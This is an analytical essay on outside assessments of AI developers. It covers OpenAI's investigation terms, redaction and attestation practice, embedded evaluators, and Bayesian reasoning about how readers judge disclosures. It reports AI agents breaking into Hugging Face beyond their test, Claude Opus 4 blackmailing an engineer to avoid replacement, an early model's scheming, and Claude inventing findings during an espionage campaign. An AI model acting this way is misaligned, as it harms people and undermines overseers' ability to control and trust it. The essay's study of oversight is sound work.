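The scope of an investigation matters as much as the access. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. It told Wijk and colleagues that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the shared software service that day. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to check this. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones that METR had proposed the day before for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The question was reasonable, but a yes would also make the incident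 look less like a general problem with OpenAI's models.

Three of METR's proposed topics were missing: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training. On these terms, the investigators could establish what the agents did during one week in July, but not how readily OpenAI's models behave this way in general.

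A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, says that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The letter is roughly right about the data, since nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. "Dictated" fits the dates but seems too strong for the questions, most of which were close to METR's own list.

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. If Transluce found a similar tendency in another internal model, it would have to leave that out of the public report. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read it.

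Money seems to be a smaller problem than access. METR accepts access and tokens from developers but no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing at OpenAI. METR can afford to refuse fees because it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

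But METR can't buy access to a developer. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The same pressure probably affects other organizations that depend on the same handful of companies, though few would admit to it.

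### How to read a redaction statement

In a redaction statement, an outside reviewer publicly says whether the developer removed material important to the conclusions. According to the statement at the top of the August report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted".

Readers can see from the noted exceptions where the public version has gaps. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotes in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others, marking these with curly braces. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

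Suppose outsiders carry out 100 reviews, and in 30 of them the developer removes something important. If every reviewer has to state whether this happened, readers see 70 reports with a statement that nothing important was removed and 30 with a warning that something was.

- **The reviewer says nothing important is missing.** Readers can treat the report as a fair account of what the reviewer saw.
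- **The reviewer says something important is missing.** Readers can still give weight to the conclusions, because the reviewer has seen the hidden evidence, but they have to take the reviewer's word for them. They also shouldn't be reassured if the report doesn't mention a problem.
- **The reviewer may not say.** All 100 reports look alike, so readers have to allow a 30% chance that any one of them is missing something important. The 70 developers that removed nothing important get no credit for it.

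Reviewers can misjudge what is important, or give in to a developer they hope to work with again. If they wrongly issue clean statements in six of the 30 cases, readers will see 76 clean statements, of which about 8% are misleading, still far below 30%.

The monitoring review is an example of the last case. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers can't tell whether the summary leaves out something that matters. If the two sides agreed to this restriction before the review began, it isn't a sign of bad findings, because nobody knew then what the reviewers would find. A company that agreed to disclosure at the start and withdrew its permission after reading the draft would deserve much more suspicion. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

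Whether non-public information is withheld or released by default also matters. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so a fact stayed secret until the company agreed to release it. When a company instead has a right to redact, the reviewer writes the report first and the company has to object to particular passages. The same facts may come out either way, but redaction leaves a record of the company's objections, at least with the reviewer.

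Redaction statements cover only material that the reviewer saw. After their second visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had transcripts containing about 30% of the relevant activity. If they had published then and OpenAI had removed nothing, they could have truthfully said that nothing was redacted, even though their transcripts lacked most of the relevant activity.

Readers need to know what the developer refused to show. Transluce has the best published term on this. It will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

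Some readers think that redaction rights rule out independence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" and that no other industry would call the result independent. OpenAI's formal right to redact covered only non-public information, but that included nearly everything the investigators learned inside the company, so the right was very broad. OpenAI also suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone, which the investigators could presumably have refused. The commenter also argued that OpenAI could refuse future access if it disliked the report, which is close to what the investigators admit about their own judgment calls.

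The strongest evidence against the commenter is the report itself, which contradicted OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Readers can give these unfavorable findings particular weight because they were published even though the company could have tried to remove the evidence for them. Readers can infer less from the absence of other unfavorable findings.

### What the company vouches for

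Assessors can't check everything, so they sometimes rely on an attestation, a developer's formal statement that something is true. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems for the originals. The report attributes many other claims to OpenAI, including that the main model was never meant for the public. The investigators hadn't agreed to examine whether that model might have contributed to public models indirectly, such as by generating training data.

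Apollo's agreement uses attestations differently. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it has established the fact independently and can report it, unless OpenAI successfully requests a redaction. If the records are unclear, Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI must then confirm the story or decline, and Apollo can tell the public if OpenAI declines.

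The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumors, which is fair, since the engineer may be wrong. It also replaces ordinary silence with a refusal to answer a direct question, which is usually more informative. How much readers learn from the refusal depends on how specific Apollo is allowed to be. They would learn a great deal from "OpenAI declined to attest that its monitoring ran continuously in May" but almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation."

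Even a specific refusal wouldn't prove that the engineer was right, because a company may decline for legal reasons or because it can't establish the facts either. The refusal would still give readers a reason to look harder at the topic. Attestations also make it easier to hold a company responsible later, because a company that says something false in a formal statement can't easily claim that it merely left something out.

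### Employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues take this to mean access comparable to that of senior alignment researchers or staff who assess similar risks.

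OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope would be narrower than it had proposed. OpenAI and METR had agreed only preliminarily on a second, broader review of OpenAI's monitoring.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, the group that documented the wiki episode, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive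 conversation.

The approval rule seems more harmful than the lack of access to Slack. Years of messages would expose a lot of private and commercial information unrelated to safety, and OpenAI could reasonably offer a search of the relevant channels instead. But the employees with the most to tell an assessor may be the ones managers wouldn't think to list, or would rather leave out. If employees have to go through the company, some will decide not to talk.

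Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI. Different terms can make sense, since Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and Transluce reviews tests, but they make the results harder to compare.

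Thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they break Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Such a check could have helped settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its framework meant. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire may still make the models safer, but work done mainly for the company gives the public less information than an independent assessment would.

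OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce's agreement lends some support to the promise of deeper access, because the two sides state in it that they intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

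The company's worries about secrecy are also reasonable. An embedded assessor may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product or learn how the company trains its models, and could later work for a rival. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes no sensitive information got out.

Developers can reduce these risks without restricting what assessors investigate. OpenAI escorted Rein and his colleague and gave them devices that never left the building. Charnock and colleagues also suggest waiting periods before an assessor may join a competitor. They note that certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. They argue that, with strong enough rules, an assessor could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

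Developers also have the less sympathetic worry that assessors will find something that ends up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court order that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI announced its four agreements on the same day that California sued it, so its lawyers probably considered this possibility. This risk may be a good reason to agree in advance on how to handle legal demands, but it doesn't justify hiding a safety problem.

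OpenAI said the assessments also help it honor the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had promised to let outsiders assess its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary accord on September 29, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's four agreements could plausibly meet that promise and still fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Altman's promise is the better standard for judging the agreements because it is more demanding.

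### The October dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access and scope. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given Altman's public promise, and says nobody had a good answer. All three consider the November terms a retreat from that promise and think the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

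The stated reason omits what the researchers shared, who received it, and whether the recipients already had permission to see similar material. A reader would need these facts to judge the dismissals, because giving an assessor a transcript a day before the paperwork was complete would be very different from leaking a training method. The researchers may also have broken a rule that was too strict. Balesni's account concerns the negotiations, so it doesn't settle whether the stated reason was true.

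The dismissals may affect later assessments regardless of what the researchers did. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs over sharing information with outsiders has good reason to be careful with the next group, especially if OpenAI has to approve the conversation. Apollo's assessors may struggle to tell whether an employee is being cautious or has nothing to report. OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling staff exactly what they may share with assessors and promising not to punish them for sharing it.

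### How much to publish, and how much assurance it gives

Charnock and colleagues describe four options for what a developer and its assessor can publish about a review: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. The monitoring review produced a summary, and the Hugging Face investigation produced a detailed report.

If nobody announces a review, outsiders can't ask what it found. Announcing only that a review took place may mislead them, because many readers will assume that a company that invites reviewers has passed. Summaries give the main findings without the evidence, so readers have to trust the reviewer's judgment about what to include. Only a detailed report lets other experts check the reasoning.

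Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and the assessor would keep editorial control and say whether any removed information was important to the conclusions. The developer would then publish a plan for acting on the recommendations. If a serious concern remained unresolved, the assessor could take it to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency.

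They also mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would bring back the problem of selective publication. If ten developers agreed to reviews and the three with the worst findings withdrew, readers would see seven fairly favorable reports and might conclude that the industry was in good shape. A developer that wants this right should at least announce the review before it starts, so that outsiders notice if no report appears.

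When an assessor arrives on an agreed date, the company has had time to prepare. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as an option but recommend continuous assessment, partly because developers change their models and monitoring so often. Rein and Kaufman examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before July 21, and OpenAI was already changing the system during their visit. When their summary came out three months later, readers couldn't use it to judge how well the then-current system worked.

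A separate 2026 proposal would make such differences easier to see by grading audits of AI developers on four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if someone were trying to deceive the auditors. Readers could judge from the level how hard a problem would have been to hide, which they can't learn from the word "independent".

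OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots have fixed end dates and rely partly on what the company chooses to show, so they belong near the bottom of such a scale. Anthropic's March pilot, with one METR employee on site for three weeks, belongs there too. METR has since published two outside reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but a reviewer starts from an argument the company wrote. Amodei has promised an ongoing arrangement, which would improve on a short pilot if the assessors can choose what to look at and publish what they find.

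## Why one disclosure moves readers differently

Even a detailed report by an investigator with good access won't convince everyone. Suppose a developer announces that its newest model can break into well-defended computer systems. One reader becomes more worried about the model, while another decides the company is advertising. One of them may be reasoning badly, or they may just have started with different opinions of the company.

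### An alarming report from two kinds of developer

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

A reader's prior is the probability he gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If his prior is 50%, his odds are 1 to 1, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

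To work out the likelihood ratio, a reader has to judge how candid the developer is. Suppose a candid developer issues an alarming report with probability 0.8 if the risk from its model is high and 0.1 if it is low. A publicity-seeking developer does so with probability 0.7 either way, because alarming reports get attention. Two readers both initially put the probability of high risk at 50%, but one puts the probability that the developer is candid at 90% and the other puts it at 10%.

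For the trusting reader, the probability of an alarming report is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.79 if the risk is high and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is about 4.9, so his estimate that the risk is high rises from 50% to 83%. For the distrustful reader, the two probabilities are 0.71 and 0.64. The ratio is only 1.1, so his estimate rises from 50% to 53%. Both readers reasoned correctly from the same report.

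The report should also change what readers think of the developer. Now suppose that both readers start out 50% confident that the developer is candid, but disagree about the risk. The table gives their beliefs after an alarming report, and after the reassuring one the developer would otherwise have published.

| Prior on high risk | High risk, after alarming report | Candor, after alarming report | High risk, after reassuring report | Candor, after reassuring report |
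|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 51% | 79% | 47% |
| 10% | 17% | 20% | 4% | 73% |

The alarming report reduces the skeptic's trust from 50% to about 20%. Among 1,000 developers that matched his beliefs, 500 would be candid and 500 would be publicity seekers, and 50 in each group would have high-risk models. The candid developers would issue 85 alarming reports, 40 about high-risk models and 45 about low-risk ones. The publicity seekers would issue 350. So 85 of the 435 alarming reports, or about 20%, would come from candid developers.

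The report raises the skeptic's estimate of high risk from 10% to 17%. But he thinks high risk is rare, so he expects most alarms to be false and most false alarms to come from publicity seekers. With these numbers, an alarming report raises the developer's reputation only among readers who were already more than about 86% sure that the risk was high.

A second alarming report from the developer does little to persuade the skeptic. If it is as likely as the first, his estimate of the risk rises only to 20%, and his trust falls to 13%.

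*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) analyzes the same problem for news outlets. Consumers who are unsure of an outlet's quality think better of it when its reports match what they already believe. Outlets that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports toward their customers' beliefs. This can leave everyone worse off, including the customers, who get less accurate news. An outlet may hold back a story that contradicts its audience's beliefs even if it thinks the story is true (Chicago Booth, *Spin Cycle*).

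An AI developer with mostly skeptical readers has the same incentive. A reassuring report would raise its reputation for candor among those readers to 73%, and an alarming one would cut it to 20%. Wanting to look honest could therefore give a developer a reason to report less honestly. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that slanting should be less severe when consumers get independent evidence of what happened, which is another argument for outside checks.

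### How rational readers can move in opposite directions

In the example so far, both readers raise their estimates of the risk, by different amounts. But suppose the less trustworthy kind of developer exaggerates imaginary dangers and hides real ones, so that it issues an alarming report with probability 0.7 if the risk is low and 0.3 if it is high. Of two readers who start out thinking high risk is 50% likely, the one who is 90% sure the developer is candid now goes up to 82%, and the one who is 10% sure goes down to 35%.

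*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives a simpler example. Smith and Jones have left a chess game unfinished. Alice and Bob look at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is.

Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions, assuming they agree on how the evidence comes about. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, both people must move in the same direction, whatever their priors. They can move in opposite directions only if the evidence also depends on another factor and they disagree about that factor. For Alice and Bob, the other factor is who has the white pieces, and for readers of an AI report, it is what kind of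 company wrote it.

The researchers also checked whether such cases require carefully chosen numbers. They generated random probabilities for three simple structures that allow divergence, 20,000 times for each of two ways of drawing the numbers. Between about 5% and 12% of these trials produced divergence. This suggests that rational divergence isn't a freak result, though it doesn't show how many real disputes are rational.

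### The death penalty experiment

Many psychologists thought that people whose opinions moved further apart after seeing the same evidence had to be irrational. They usually cited *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). *Biased assimilation* surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each of these students read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. One study compared neighboring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither side consistently had the better study.

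Students rated how well each study was done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study favoring deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other study, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. This tendency to accept agreeable evidence and look for faults in the rest is called biased assimilation. At the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

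After reading only a short statement of each result, though, both groups had reported shifting their views toward it. Their views diverged after they read about the methods, criticisms and replies, which gave them material to argue with.

Lord and colleagues objected that the students strengthened their original belief with evidence they had already judged in the light of that belief, which looks like counting the same opinion twice. They didn't object to the ratings themselves, since anyone would be more suspicious of a study reporting that a herb cures cancer than of one reporting that it does nothing.

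Jern and colleagues argue that it isn't always a mistake. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and also 80% sure that most experts believe it doesn't. She thinks researchers' opinions affect their results, so studies nearly always come out right when most experts are right, but are as likely to go one way as the other when most experts are wrong. Two conflicting studies therefore make it more likely, in her view, that the experts are wrong, which probably means the death penalty works. With the numbers in the paper, her confidence should rise from 80% to about 88%. Bob holds the opposite beliefs, so his confidence should fall from 20% to about 12%.

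Jern and colleagues argue only that the 1979 results can't rule out that the students reasoned like this. Nobody knows whether they did. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, also argue that this kind of polarization is consistent with an unbiased reading of the evidence.

Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled people's priors. They gave 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, grouped into two classes, and then two contradictory test results. Bayes' rule implied that some participants should become more certain of their first diagnosis and others less certain. In a version that reminded people that the two tests couldn't both be right, 43% of those who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less certain, even among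 people who should have become more certain. The researchers call this "qualified support" for their account, which seems fair.

### Do people really move away from the evidence?

The 1979 experiment relied on students' own reports of how much their views had changed, and people may be poor judges of this. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in the changes that people reported on capital punishment. But replications that compared people's views before and after didn't find that the two sides had moved apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent. Some of what looks like polarization is people with no opinion forming a moderate one.

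The other weakness was that all the students saw mixed evidence, so there was no group to compare them with. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) fixed this in three experiments by randomly assigning people to different evidence.

- On gun control, 2,122 Americans saw evidence for it, evidence against it or none, shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The evidence barely changed their views on specific policies. Evidence against gun control did reduce general support for stricter laws, by about 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favored them.
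- On the minimum wage, 1,170 people watched two videos. Compared with people who saw one video from each side, supporters of a higher wage who saw two opposing videos lowered the wage they preferred by about $1.70. Opponents who saw two supportive videos raised theirs by about $0.60, though that estimate is less certain.
- On the death penalty, 683 people read pairs of reports adapted from the 1979 materials. Two reports in favor of deterrence, rather than two against, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike.

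Of the 24 main estimates, 23 were in the direction of the evidence and 11 were statistically significant. These are averages, so a few people may still have moved away from the evidence.

The death penalty experiment also included 118 people who saw one report from each side, as in 1979, and their responses almost exactly matched the earlier result. People on each side rated the report that supported their view as better done, by about three points, and said they had moved further toward their original position. Biased assimilation therefore seems robust, but it doesn't stop people from learning, because a reader can criticize a report's methods and still move closer to its conclusion.

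Attitudes moved less than factual beliefs. Reading two positive reports rather than two negative ones raised support for the death penalty by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. People may similarly accept that an AI model broke into a company's servers without changing their minds about whether governments should regulate AI.

Guess and Coppock also review earlier experiments, a few of which found backlash. In one, correcting false beliefs about vaccines made the most reluctant people less willing to vaccinate, and a second experiment found the same. A well-known experiment also found that corrections of political news stories backfired, but when researchers later tried 36 versions of its design on different issues, they found the effect in only one.

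### Telling rational divergence from motivated reading

Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence to favor a conclusion one would like to be true. It can look exactly like the rational divergence above, because a reader who distrusts a company for good reasons and a reader who just dislikes its message will both dismiss the report. Researchers have tried several ways to distinguish the two kinds of reasoning.

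In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime and climate change. For each question, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. A rational reader would learn nothing about the source from the message, having considered both directions equally likely.

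Participants considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, so each source was equally likely to send either message, and neither message should have affected their trust in the source. But on average, they thought a message that suited their political party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than one that didn't. The effect was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again a year later with new participants. This is good evidence of motivated reasoning, though the effect is moderate.

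The same design would work for AI. Researchers could ask readers to guess how often a model broke its rules in a set of tests, tell them the true figure was higher or lower than they guessed, and see whether worried readers trusted "higher" more than relaxed readers did.

Another test uses a property of Bayes' rule that Dorst describes in *Rational Polarization*. Under the standard assumptions, a rational person can't expect his opinion to shift one way on balance, because it should already equal the average of the opinions he might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. The skeptic in the table expects an alarming report about 44% of the time, which would lower his trust to 20%, and a reassuring one about 56% of the time, which would raise it to 73%. The weighted average is about 50%, where he started.

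A reader who loses trust in a developer when it reports danger should gain some when it reports safety. Someone who calls every alarming report hype and every reassuring one a cover-up, and trusts the company less each time, breaks this rule. Dorst thinks the standard assumptions behind the rule are wrong and that people can sometimes polarize predictably without being irrational. Even so, a reader who finds that every possible report would confirm his view has good reason to check his reasoning.

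Researchers can also compare people's conclusions with a calculated benchmark. Before a report comes out, they could ask readers how likely the company is to publish an alarming result if the risk is high, and how likely if it is low. The answers determine how far the result should shift each reader's estimate of the risk. *Bayesian or biased?* describes such a comparison for political beliefs. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the benchmark, which counts against the idea that clever people are simply better at defending what they already believe.

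A reader could pass this last test and still be biased, because his motives may already have affected his opinion of the company. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models how the wish to reach one conclusion can distort beliefs about related matters, such as whether a newspaper that criticizes a favorite politician is honest. An investor who wants AI to be safe may decide that a safety team is seeking publicity, and then apply Bayes' rule correctly to that assumption. Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* argues that a clean test has to change people's motives experimentally, and that earlier studies hadn't managed to do this. For example, researchers could randomly give some readers a financial stake in one answer before they judge the source.

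### Evidence that should move both readers

The two readers in the first example disagreed because an alarming report was informative if it came from one kind of developer and nearly worthless if it came from the other. Evidence should move both readers if, for either kind of developer, it would be much more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false.

Damaging admissions can work this way. A developer that wants publicity may enjoy announcing that its model is dangerously capable, because that may impress investors. It gains much less from admitting, as OpenAI did about the June 27 alert, that its staff saw a warning and let a test continue.

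Suppose a candid developer admits to poor controls with probability 0.6 if they are poor and 0.02 if they are fine, perhaps because staff misread the evidence. For a publicity seeker, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01. Two readers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the controls are poor. After an admission, the reader who was 90% sure that the developer is candid raises that chance to 97%, and the reader who was 10% sure raises it to 93%. The admission also improves the developer's reputation for candor. A reader who initially sees a 50% chance that the developer is candid and a 10% chance that the controls are poor ends up 80% sure that the developer is candid.

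Readers learn less about a company's candor when an admission does the company little harm. A company loses little by admitting an incident just before a journalist publishes the story, and it may also admit a small fault to make a larger claim more believable. In both cases, the admitted fact is probably true.

Predictions help if the developer commits to them before it has the results. Suppose a publicity seeker with a low-risk model can run ten independent tests, each with a 10% chance of an alarming result through luck. It has a 65% chance of getting at least one alarming result, which it can publish. If it must name a single test and an alarming score in advance, its chance falls to 10%, the same as the candid developer's in the first example. If both kinds of developer also had an 80% chance of an alarming result when the risk was high, such a result would move both readers from 50%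 to 89%, because it would no longer matter which kind had run the test.

This requires someone to verify that the developer ran the test it named and published the score. The prediction also has to be precise, or the developer can argue about its meaning afterwards, as OpenAI did with its own framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

A check by a source that both readers trust makes their opinions of the developer matter less. The skeptic from earlier, who puts high risk at 10%, moved to 17% after an alarming report from a source he was 50% sure was candid. The same report from an outside reviewer he is 90% sure is candid moves him to 35%. But his trust in the reviewer also falls to 69%, so a reviewer can lose its credibility by repeatedly bringing unwelcome news.

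Few reviewers have the trust of every side, so a developer could ask two to work together, one known for worrying about AI and one known for doubting those worries. Before either saw the data, they would agree on a test and on what each result would mean. A reader who rejected the joint finding would then have to explain what was wrong with a method that an expert from the reader's own side had approved.

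## How rival camps read the disclosures of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. US Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. LeCun used "regulatory capture" to mean that a company was trying to shape the rules to hold back its competitors.

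Murphy read the report as a warning and LeCun read it as a sales pitch, largely because they assumed different things about Anthropic's motives. Readers could have disagreed in the same way since Anthropic's blackmail test in May 2025, and the disagreement widened with the incidents of 2026.

### The blackmail test

In the test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic reported in the system card that Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values.

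Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model and concluded that they weren't a major new risk.

Both descriptions can be true, because the 84% applies only inside the scenario. Readers also need to know how often real work puts a model in a similar position. Suppose people give a model a billion tasks. If one task in ten million puts it in that position, one would expect 84 blackmail attempts. If only one in ten billion does, there would probably be none. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of this rate.

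Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" but said it still showed that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning. That seems fair. Worried readers could find stronger evidence elsewhere in the card. Apollo Research tested an early version, found that it schemed far more readily than any model Apollo had studied before, and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic thought the early version schemed largely because it was too obedient to harmful instructions, and released a later version instead.

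Some of the card has little value as publicity. Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training, and that early versions of the model readily took actions like planning terrorist attacks when prompted. A company that only wanted to make its model sound powerful could have kept the dataset mistake to itself.

### The espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers an operation the company detected in mid-September. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

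Security specialists criticized Anthropic's report for leaving out the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that such reports usually include so that defenders can search their own networks for the same attackers. A consultant called Kostas T described it as "90% Flex 10% Value", according to the technology news site The Stack, and another specialist complained that readers could verify very little of it. Anthropic could probably have included some traces, since the security company Volexity had done so a month earlier in a report on a hacking group that it believed was using language models.

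Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities and, where appropriate, with the affected organizations, so the people who most needed the traces may already have had them. Omitting the traces made the report less useful and harder to check, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerated.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* covers doubts about Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure, which depends heavily on what one counts. In the two worked examples in Anthropic's report, Claude worked for between one and six hours, and people spent between two and 20 minutes reviewing the results. By time, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work, but they made every decision in those examples to go ahead with an attack or take the data. It is therefore reasonable to call the operation both "largely autonomous" and "under human control".

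### Publicity and favorable rules

LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would eliminate open-source models, which anyone can download. A month before the espionage report came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called Sacks's criticism "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

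This reading assumes that developers profit from fear, either because frightening models impress customers or because only large companies can afford to comply with strict rules. LeCun's own employer, Meta, also had an interest because it was a leading publisher of open models.

The espionage report is the best evidence for the publicity reading. Anthropic chose what to publish and when, outsiders couldn't check most of it, and the company ended by arguing that Claude's abilities make it "crucial for cyber defense". But Anthropic also made Claude look less useful for both hacking and defense by saying that it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have credentials that didn't work.

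Frightening the government can also hurt an AI developer. In the early summer of 2026, US export controls disrupted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for about two weeks, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the company might have avoided this with a different political communications strategy. Anthropic's critics could reply that even if frightening the government backfired, the company may still have intended to do it.

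Critics have made similar arguments about the incidents of 2026. They point out that a spam filter caught Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police and that Wikimedia found no compromised systems. They argue that coverage includes only the frightening stories and leaves out the ordinary runs in which nothing goes wrong. They also argue that the companies that warn loudest help shape the response.

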